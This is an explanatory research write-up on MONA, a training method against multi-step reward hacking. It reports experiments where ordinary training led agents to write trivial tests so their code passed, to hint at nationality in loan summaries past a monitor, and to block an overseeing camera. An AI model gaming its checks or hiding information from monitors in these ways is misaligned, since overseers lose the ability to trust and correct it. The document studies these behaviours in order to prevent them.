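Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn 0.9, and the program earns 0.6 because it fails some of them. Trivial tests also earn 0.9, because the reward checks only that they are correct, and the program earns 1.0 because it passes them all. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it credits the trivial tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.5. MONA leaves the program's reward out of the credit for the tests, so both kinds get 0.9 and the agent has no reason to move towards trivial tests. If an overseer's approval of thoroughness also counted towards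 the reward, thorough tests would earn more than trivial ones.

The team tested three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model trained in the ordinary way earned a higher reward but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests. With MONA it earned less and did better on the hidden tests, in ten runs of each method.
- **Loan applications.** The model summarised an application and then decided on it from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the decision that earned the reward, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. With MONA it reached roughly the best score possible without nationality.
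- **A toy grid with a camera.** The agent should push one box into a hole, but can earn more by blocking the camera that watches the hole. In the results that the team released for a small neural network, ordinary training led to this 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

Both methods used the same rewards in the language model settings, so the improvement came from how training assigned credit. The loan monitor was a frozen copy of a Flash model, not a weaker one, so the weak-to-strong case remains untested.

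### What approval may depend on

Approval must not depend on the actual outcome of the agent's action. In a variant of the loan experiment, the team had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the hacking returned.

MONA's use of feedback in advance conflicts with waiting for the outcome before giving feedback. Seeing the outcome helps an overseer who misjudges a single action, but feedback based on outcomes also rewards any hidden chain of actions that produces a good-looking result. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to give feedback in advance and deal with misjudged single actions by other means, such as better oversight. MONA doesn't prevent those misjudgements, so the agent can still gain by making one action look better than it is. A weak judge that accepts convincing wrong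 answers would remain exploitable at every step.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid task with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to hack, so the run cannot show whether learned approval is safe.

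### The cost in capability

MONA's drawback is that the agent does not learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a blunder. Training on the game's result could reinforce such a move, but training on an overseer's approval probably would not.

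A developer can recover some of this by extending the training horizon to a few steps. In the grid task, longer horizons generally improved performance but also made hacking more likely, and when approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. The developer also has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as agents can do more in one step.

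Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring a better first response. MONA also limits the capabilities that weak-to-strong supervision is meant to bring out. A student could still outperform its supervisor, but it would learn only the long-range plans whose value the supervisor can recognise in advance.
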